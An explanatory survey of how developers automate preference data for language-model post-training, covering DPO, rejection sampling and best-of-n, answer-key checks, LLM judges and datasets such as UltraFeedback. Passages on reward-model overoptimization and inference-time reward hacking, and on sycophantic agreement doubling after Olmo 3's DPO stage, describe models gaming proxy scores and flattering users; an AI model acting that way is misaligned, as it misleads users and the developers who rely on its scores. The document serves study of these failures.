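# Rejection sampling, execution feedback and constitutional feedback as automated sources of preference data

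## What preference data are and why developers automate them

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In early systems, people chose the better answer. Now a program or another model often does so by comparing an answer with a known result, running code or applying written principles. These techniques are usually called rejection sampling, execution feedback and constitutional feedback.

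### One prompt, two answers

PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models, contains the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this record as its running example, and it is enough to define most of the vocabulary.

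The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, including "Jacob Zuma" and the Ramaphosa answer, and training shifts those probabilities. Demonstration data provide one good answer to each prompt, here the Ramaphosa answer, which the policy learns to imitate. A preference pair includes both answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, so the policy can also learn to move away from the rejected answer.

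The label is a single bit that records which answer was chosen, but not why. The chosen answer correctly names Ramaphosa, but it is also longer, more polite and more hedged. A policy trained on thousands of similar pairs might learn to name presidents correctly, or it might learn to add needless caveats.

### How people label pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. They first wrote demonstrations that went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked answers from the company's models, four to nine at a time. Ranking collects pairs efficiently because K ranked answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and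 nine give 36.

Anthropic's version, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, was closer to ordinary use. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any topic. At each turn, the model gave two answers and they picked the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one if their job was to attack the model. They could also mark how strong their preference was, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest mark. The researchers expected workers to do little fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

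### From labels to a trained policy

The classical way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. Nobody observes the true score of an answer, only which of two answers won, so a formula has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. With x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, it states

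P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the labelled pairs.

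Developers then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy generates a new answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

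This procedure is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with a known result about the penalised objective. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the frozen copy. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

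where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards. So Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, for one pair:

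L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Each inner logarithm, or log-ratio, measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Before the first update, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the value Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used in *Human or Synthetic?*, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.97.

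DPO also weights each pair by how wrong the policy still is about it. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to about 0.38, and it would keep falling as the gap grew. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the −1 means the chosen answer has become less likely than it was before training.

Neither method requires a person to make the pairs, and feedback does not have to come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced KTO, which trains the policy on single answers labelled good or bad. They describe such data as more abundant than pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect. In reinforcement learning, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Recent open pipelines combine several of these methods. For example, Olmo 3, a model from late 2025, was trained on demonstrations,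 then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning using rewards that a program can verify.

### Why developers want to automate the labelling

The obvious reason to automate preference data is cost. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier data collection paid its crowdworkers. Their synthetic pairs, generated by one small open model and labelled by a larger one, cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Human-labelled pairs are therefore roughly 130 times as expensive for helpfulness.

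The human figure is a rough estimate of what commissioning such data would cost, and it covers only the annotators' pay. Even at a dollar a pair, the lowest price Banerjee and colleagues tried, a human-annotated pair costs about a hundred times as much as the cheaper synthetic pair. But a cheaper pair may not improve a model as much. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, synthetic pairs gave better results than human ones at small budgets, but most of their benefit came within the first few hundred dollars.

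Developers also automate for speed, because people can read only so many answers in a day. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated 26 million preference pairs from public datasets to train reward models. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims. Language models labelled similar pairs, using the human verdicts as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The rest came from the second stage, in which models and automatic filters worked without human labelling.

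Developers also automate because some labelling takes expertise. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday messages is nicer, but far fewer people can find the wrong step in a long proof, and those who can are expensive and get tired. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they automated because quality is hard to maintain at scale when labelling takes expertise, experience, care or patience.

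The last reason is that people disagree about which answer is better. Two labellers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that labellers comparing summaries agreed about 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the figure was 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

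Newer numbers look no better. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three disagreed on 8%. On average, a pair of annotators agreed 57% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two authors labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% of them for helpfulness but 60% for summaries.

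How far automation helps here depends on why people disagree. Some disagreements come from error, which averaging reduces. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Other disagreements come from differing tastes or values, which the basic Bradley–Terry model cannot represent because it assumes one hidden score that everybody shares. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' answers express no real preference, so developers should ask whether a label measures anything before deciding how to combine it with others.

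Automation works well for problems with a known answer, because a script gives the same verdict every time. On matters of taste, replacing forty people with one model hides their disagreement without resolving it. The model that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness pairs voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of its votes matched its majority verdict. Its labels could still be wrong, since this figure measures only consistency.

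### The Qwen2 scheme

Qwen2, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2024, illustrates the range of methods because its developers matched the source of the label to the kind of task. For the human-annotated part of the data, they first tagged a large collection of instructions by topic, selected a varied subset, and had Qwen models add constraints to make the instructions harder. Models of several sizes then answered, and human annotators ranked the answers, which produced both demonstrations and preference pairs. Automated methods supplied the rest of the data.

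For mathematics and similar tasks, a model generated several solutions to each problem. The developers kept those that reached the correct final answer and that the model rated as reasonable, and used them as demonstrations. They made preference pairs by matching correct solutions with incorrect ones.

For programming, a model wrote both the solutions and the test cases, and the developers ran the solutions against the tests. They extended this method to non-programming instructions that contain a checkable constraint. If the prompt sets a length limit, for example, a model writes a small Python function that measures the answer's length, and running it shows whether the answer is within the limit.

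Literary writing has no such check, so the developers took good works from the public domain and had a model write instructions that each work could answer. This gives demonstrations but no rejected answers.

For safety and values, they compiled principles, some to follow and some to avoid, and instructed models to produce answers that complied with the principles or departed from them. Unlike the other methods, this one labels each answer according to the instruction behind it, before anyone has looked at the answer. If a model writes a harmless answer when told to write a harmful one, the pair will be wrong unless a later check catches the error.

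Labels fixed in advance have since become common elsewhere. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The rest of the set was 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The larger model is usually better, so the label is usually right, and labeling takes no work beyond generating the answers. But such pairs may also teach unintended behavior. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage, and training on the large-against-small pairs alone raised it more than training on the judged pairs alone.

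### Generating, checking, selecting, training

These methods share a sequence of steps. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers construct preference data, divides the work into synthesising answers, evaluating them, and putting the verdicts into a form that training can use. Training itself is a fourth step.

For example, a policy might generate eight solutions to a problem whose answer is known to be 408. A script checks the last line of each and finds that three end in 408. Pairing each right solution with each wrong one gives fifteen possible pairs, and the developer must decide how many and which ones to keep. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found that a large difference in quality between the two answers was critical for DPO, so they deliberately made some rejected answers worse. If all eight solutions are right or all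 eight are wrong, there are no pairs to choose from, so problems that are far too easy or far too hard for the policy drop out.

Developers can use the same verdicts for training in several ways. They can use the three correct solutions as demonstrations, the pairs for DPO, or all eight solutions, labeled good or bad, for KTO. They can also store nothing and use each verdict immediately as a reward for the policy.

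## Sampling several answers and keeping the best

A script that compares eight solutions with the known answer 408 and sorts them into right and wrong performs a simple kind of rejection sampling. Researchers use that term both for a statistical method that draws exact samples from a chosen distribution and for the common practice of generating several answers and keeping the best one, or all the correct ones.

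### Two procedures with one name

Statistical rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution q when one can only draw from another distribution, p. The user picks a number M large enough that M·p(y) is at least q(y) for every outcome y. The procedure then draws y from p, accepts it with probability q(y) / (M·p(y)), and otherwise discards it and draws again.

Suppose p gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the user wants them equally often. The smallest M that works is 2.5. The rule accepts A with probability 0.5 / (2.5 × 0.8) = 0.25 and always accepts B. Out of 100 draws, it keeps about 20 A's and 20 B's. The kept answers follow q exactly, but the rule discards the other 60 or so draws.

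Language-model developers usually mean something cruder. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, in their field the term usually refers to best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, showed how the two procedures are related. Their target q is the ideal policy from the derivation of DPO, which is the frozen policy reweighted by exp(r/β). The normalising sum Z(x) cancels, and the acceptance probability becomes

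exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β ),

where r_max is the highest score among the candidates. With β = 0.5, an answer that scores one point below the best survives with probability 0.14. As β shrinks towards zero, only the top scorer survives, which is best-of-n. As β grows, nearly every answer survives. A small β therefore means trusting the reward model a lot, and best-of-n trusts it completely.

To test this, Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt, used the acceptance rule to select eight, and had a reward model label pairs of these. Human raters then compared three models trained with the same loss. For summaries, they preferred the model trained on these pairs 48% of the time, the one trained on existing human-labelled pairs 21% of the time, and the one trained on pairs sampled without the acceptance rule 10% of the time. For dialogue, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, in the same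 order. The reward model had 11 billion parameters and the policy only 770 million, so some of the advantage over human-labelled pairs may come from what the larger model had learned. This cannot explain the advantage over the unfiltered pairs, because the same reward model labelled both sets.

The exact procedure becomes impractical when β is small. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example where β = 0.1 and a typical answer scores one point below the best. The acceptance rate is then about 0.00004, or fewer than one draw in 20,000, so 64 candidates are far too few. The paper instead approaches the target through a series of intermediate distributions, each close enough to the previous one that more than a third of the draws are accepted.

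Keeping every correct answer is rejection sampling in the full statistical sense. Let p be the policy's distribution, s the probability that the policy is correct, and q the policy's distribution restricted to correct answers. Then q(y) equals p(y)/s for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Rejection sampling accepts an answer y with probability q(y)/(M p(y)), so with M = 1/s it accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones.

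### Checking final answers in mathematics

Developers commonly collect mathematical demonstrations by keeping the solutions whose final answer matches a known one, as Qwen2's developers did. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) explains that this method suits mathematics because the filtering requires an answer key.

To compare a solution with the answer key, the script has to find the final answer in the text and recognise that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% may be the same number. If it doesn't, it rejects a correct answer, which is called a false fail. This does little harm when developers only collect demonstrations, since they lose just one, but in a preference pair it puts a correct solution on the rejected side. A mistake in the answer key is worse, because the script then discards all the correct solutions and keeps any that repeat the mistake.

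STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) was an early version of this loop. A model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Meta used a similar loop for general conversation, with a reward model in place of the answer key. For Llama 2, in 2023, it trained the model on the highest-scoring of several answers and added reinforcement learning in the last round. For Llama 3, in 2024, it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, trained the model to imitate the top-scoring one, then trained it with DPO, repeating the cycle six times.

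Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured how much the mathematical version helps. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training questions. They first trained each model on the human-written solutions, then had it write 100 new solutions to every training question. A script removed solutions whose final answer was wrong or whose equations didn't hold when evaluated in Python. Many of the remaining solutions were near copies, so the researchers kept one for each distinct list of equations. They counted 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different, so that the model could learn that the order doesn't matter. Finally, they went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on the human-written and generated solutions together.

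| | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 13B | Llama 2 13B | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, human-written solutions only | 35.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Test accuracy with the model's own solutions added | 41.7% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per 100 samples | 53.3 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Distinct correct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.19 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 2.78 |

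The four smaller models gained about five or six points. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, even though it produced the largest number of correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the model having overfitted the training questions, so that it kept writing the same few solutions. The variety of solutions seems to matter more than their number. When they kept duplicate solutions, training took much longer and three of the four models they tested did slightly worse.

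Drawing more samples from one model adds variety slowly. For the smallest model, going from 50 to 100 samples per question raised the number of distinct solutions only from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling solutions from four different models worked better, giving nearly 13 distinct solutions per question and raising LLaMA 7B to 49.3%. The 33-billion-parameter model also improved, to 57.9%, when it trained on a pool that included the smaller models' solutions, so its earlier failure came from its samples and not from an inability to learn more. However, a 65-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the four-model pool. Repeating the loop over several rounds can reduce variety further.

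### How often a prompt yields a pair

A preference pair needs a wrong answer as well as a right one. If the policy solves a problem with probability s, then k independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − s)^k and all right with probability s^k. The chance of getting at least one of each is

1 − (1 − s)^k − s^k.

The number of possible pairs also varies with difficulty. If each attempt is correct with probability s, k attempts give an average of k(k − 1)·s(1 − s) pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

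| Chance of solving the problem (s) | Chance of a usable pair, k = 8 | Average number of pairs, k = 8 | Chance of a usable pair, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 9.0 | nearly 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 14.0 | nearly 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 2.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.47 |

Unless developers correct for this, problems of medium difficulty dominate the data. The balance also shifts during training. A problem that the policy solves 20% of the time yields a pair in five cases out of six, but one that it solves 95% of the time yields a pair in only a third of cases. As the policy improves, a fixed set of problems eventually yields fewer pairs, and developers have to find harder problems or draw more samples.

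Average accuracy is a poor guide to the yield. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has 50% accuracy but produces no pairs. The 33-billion-parameter model in the table above was right in 88.7% of its samples. If every question were equally hard for it, eight samples per question would give a pair for 62% of questions. Any spread in difficulty lowers that figure.

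### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a model is asked for the area of a room that is 4 metres by 4 metres, but calculates the perimeter instead: 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. The number matches the answer key, and a Python check of the arithmetic finds no error, so the solution enters the training data as correct.

A small calculation shows when such false passes become common. Suppose the policy reasons soundly with probability v, and unsound reasoning reaches the right answer by luck with probability g. The share of unsound solutions among those that pass is

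g(1 − v) / ( v + g(1 − v) ).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, g is about 0.25. If the policy reasons soundly 80% of the time, about 6% of the solutions it keeps are unsound. That share rises to half if the policy reasons soundly 20% of the time, and to 83% at 5%. Questions with a numerical answer are safer because lucky guesses are rarer. If g is 0.02, a policy that reasons soundly 5% of the time has an unsound share of about 28%.

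A final-answer check is therefore least reliable on hard problems, and drawing more samples does not fix this. If the policy cannot solve a problem and g is 0.02, 100 samples have an 87% chance of including at least one solution that passes, and any that pass are unsound. Giving the model the answer in advance, as STaR did for failed problems, makes such solutions more likely because the model can work backwards from the answer.

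Removing duplicates has a drawback here too. If fifty solutions use the same sound method and one uses a strange method that happens to work, keeping one solution per list of equations gives both methods equal weight.

One defence is to check the reasoning itself, as the Qwen2 developers did with model ratings. Another is to train a reward model on labels for every step. Yuan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lightman and colleagues in which such labels helped more than labels for final answers. But people had to write the step labels, which brings back much of the labour that the answer key had saved.

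### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Most prompts have no answer key. For these, developers sample n answers, score each with a reward model or a judge, and keep the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the distribution of the kept answers differs more from the original policy.

A short derivation gives the size of the difference. Rank all possible answers by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. For a single random answer, u is uniform. The highest of n independent draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between this density and the uniform one is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the result is

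log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The growth is slow, since each fourfold increase in n adds less than 1.4 nats. Under the same scoring, the best of n beats a single random answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 98% for n = 64.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation above compares percentiles, but the policy produces answers, and an answer with probability 10% covers a tenth of the percentile scale. Merging those percentiles into a single outcome cannot increase the KL divergence, so the true value is at most what the formula gives.

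The formula can greatly overstate the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the worse one with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the true divergence rises toward log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and grows without limit. For long answers, the formula is usually close. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, because the same text then almost never appears twice among the n draws.

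### Overoptimization

Sampling more answers always raises the expected score of the one kept, but the score is only an estimate of quality. If the score is pushed high enough this way, true quality stops rising or starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

Measuring reward model overoptimization with human judges would require an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

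For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the original policy was

R = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a proxy's peak were at 2 nats, for example, the best n would be about 19, and the whole gain would be gone at an n of about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

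Larger proxies and more training pairs gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These peaks may not occur at the same points with human preferences, because the gold model belonged to the same family as the proxies and labelled every pair consistently, while people often disagree.

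Some of the lost quality is regression to the mean. If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, a very high score probably includes some positive noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Quality would still rise in this case, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, there must be another cause, such as errors concentrated among the highest scores.

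*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) constructs a proxy reward that is accurate except among the top-scoring few per cent of answers, where a higher score means lower quality. If this faulty region is the top 5%, the highest-scoring of four answers falls inside it 19% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 falls inside it 92% of the time. A reward model can therefore look accurate on ordinary answers and still lead to poor selections when many answers are sampled.

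### What the 2025 analyses add

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this trade-off into a theorem. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's answers, and let C measure how rarely the policy produces the good answers one hopes to find. If good simply means correct, C is 1/s, where s is again the chance of a correct answer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n above a minimum size, the shortfall from the ideal is at most a constant times

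C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n.

As n grows, the term with C shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the term with √n grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Quadrupling n cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. Huang and colleagues also proved that the loss does grow like √n in some cases, so the problem is not just that the bound is loose.

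Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derived a bound that does not grow with n. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues assume only that the average error is small, so a few rare answers can still have scores that are far too high. Aminian and colleagues' bound depends on the largest error on any answer. A large n is safe if even the largest error is small, but developers can estimate an average error from samples far more easily than they can rule out a rare large one.

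Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the scores, true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. This makes tuning easier, since a developer who finds a peak need not look for a higher one at larger n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point using answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores must come from people or from a stronger, more expensive model, so the method reduces the need for trusted labels but does not remove it.

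Other remedies make the selection less greedy. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward model's score, so a larger λ favours high scores more. Aminian and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a model judge as a stand-in for true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. Khalaf and colleagues also tested Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random and so needs only one setting. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting for soft selection was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

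*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method by Coste and colleagues that trains five reward models and subtracts a multiple of their variance from their average score. This lowers the score of an answer that only one model rates highly. The method reduced overoptimization in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but it cannot detect errors that all five models share.

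Huang and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious method that returns to the statistical form of rejection sampling. It accepts answers with a probability that rises in proportion to their score above a threshold, whereas best-of-n takes the highest-scoring answer. They compared the two methods on GSM8K with up to 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original policy, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of selection rule. Developers who build training data also use far fewer samples. At the 10 to 30 answers per prompt typical of Llama 3, the KL bound is only 1.4 to 2.4 nats per round, so a more accurate reward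 model would probably help more than a more cautious selection rule.

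## Labels from a language model acting as judge

When there is no answer key to supply labels, developers often get them from a judge, a language model that they prompt to score or compare answers. They can use the labels to train a reward model or run DPO, or use the judge to score answers directly during reinforcement learning. Many judges are general-purpose models with no special training in judging, so the prompt has to specify what makes an answer better.

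### One labelling call

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the procedure in full. They used PaLM 2, a family of Google models, to compare two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies in a conversation. Their prompt opens with instructions, which either just ask which answer is better or give detailed guidelines like those for human annotators. Worked examples may follow. For summaries, the prompt then gives the post and the two candidates, and ends with "Preferred Response=", which the model completes with a number.

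The simplest way to get the verdict is to let the model generate text and look for a "1" or a "2". Lee and colleagues instead use the probability that the model assigns to each of the two tokens. For example, the model might assign 0.61 to "1" and 0.15 to "2", with the remaining 0.24 spread over other continuations such as a line break. Dropping the other continuations and rescaling gives 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.15), or about 0.8, as the probability that answer 1 is better.

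This number holds more information than a plain "1", and a reward model can learn from it. With Δ for the difference between the two rewards and p for the judge's probability, the loss on one pair is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest where σ(Δ) = p. A label of 0.6 pulls the two rewards to a gap of about 0.4, and a label of 0.99 pulls them to a gap of 4.6. A label of exactly 1 has no such resting point, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Ordinary DPO data record only which answer won, so 0.6 and 0.99 become the same pair. Some developers also clamp the probabilities so that no label comes close to certainty.

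To add reasoning, Lee and colleagues called the model twice. They ended the first prompt by asking it to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to explain which summary was better. For the second call, they appended the explanation to the original prompt, added "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities as before.

None of these refinements raised agreement with human labels by much. With the bare question, the largest model agreed with the human label on 76.1% of summary pairs. Reasoning raised this to 77.5%, and reasoning with detailed guidelines raised it to 78.0%. For helpfulness, reasoning raised agreement by 1.3 points. For harmlessness, the best prompt had two worked examples and no reasoning. On the summary task, including eight examples lowered agreement to 69.8%, and sampling several explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered it.

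The judge's size mattered far more, as the table below shows. Lee and colleagues compare their 78% with the 73–77% agreement between human annotators on the same dataset. The comparison probably favors the judge, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

### Both orders

Swapping the positions of two answers should not change which one wins. To test this, Lee and colleagues showed the judge every pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice, which means it chose a different summary each time.

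| | Large PaLM 2 | Small | Extra-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position chosen in both orders | 18% | 21% | 56% |
| Position chosen in those cases | first, 94% | second, 91% | second, 99% |
| Agreement with human labels | 78.0% | 73.8% | 62.7% |

A judge choosing at random would pick the same position in both orderings half the time, but it would favor the first and second positions equally often. When the smallest model picked the same position twice, it almost always picked the second, so its inconsistency is bias rather than noise. The direction of the bias also differs between models of one family, so a developer has to measure it before correcting for it.

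The usual remedy for position bias is to query the judge with the answers in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. A single call would have produced either a firm preference for answer 1 or a mild preference for answer 2, depending on the order.

Averaging the two probabilities is a reasonable correction for position here. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, the log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41 imply a position effect of 0.90 and an underlying preference of 0.49. That preference corresponds to a probability of 0.62, close to the average.

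Averaging requires twice as many calls, and it can't supply a judgment the model lacks. The smallest model's 62.7% was measured after averaging. Developers can also discard pairs on which the verdict flips. With the largest model, this would remove 18% of the pairs, mostly ones where the two summaries are close or hard to compare, and leave a dataset of easier cases.

### Scoring one answer, comparing two, ranking many

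A judge can also grade each answer by itself. Lee and colleagues prompted the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a six, 0.5 to a seven and 0.3 to an eight, the weighted score is 7.1. Fractional scores matter because a judge that writes only whole numbers gives many answers the same grade, and tied answers can't form a preference pair.

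Scoring eight answers to one prompt separately takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Judging all eight together takes one call, but the judge must then keep eight texts apart, and the answers can be arranged in 40,320 orders, too many to average over. Pairwise verdicts can also form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which leaves no best answer among the three. Separate scores can't form circles, but they depend on the judge using the same scale in every call.

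There is little evidence on whether single scores or pairwise labels give better training. Lee and colleagues used the same small judge to train two summarising policies, one directly on its single scores and the other through a reward model that had learned from its pairwise labels. Annotators preferred the policy trained on single scores 60% of the time. But this policy was also trained without a reward model, so the format may not be the reason.

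### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* with GPT-4 as the judge, and many open preference datasets follow the same pattern. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, including real conversations with chatbots and questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from the small open model Pythia-12B to GPT-4 itself.

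Cui and colleagues chose the pool of models to separate style from quality. Models from one family tend to write alike, so if one family always gave the best answers, a reward model could learn to score answers by style rather than content. They therefore included models of several sizes from the same family, so that good and bad answers would be written in a similar style. They also varied each model's behaviour by adding a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to its instructions.

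GPT-4 then read the four answers together in one prompt and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing doubt where the answering model lacks knowledge. The prompt described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a rationale. This produced just over a million scores for 255,864 answers. In separate calls, GPT-4 also wrote a critique of every answer and gave it one overall grade.

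Any two answers to the same instruction form a pair if the averages of their four scores differ. With six possible pairs per instruction, the dataset could have held about 384,000 pairs. It holds 340,025, and ties probably account for most of the gap. Averaging can hide a low score on what matters most, since an answer with a 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, the same as an answer with four 4s.

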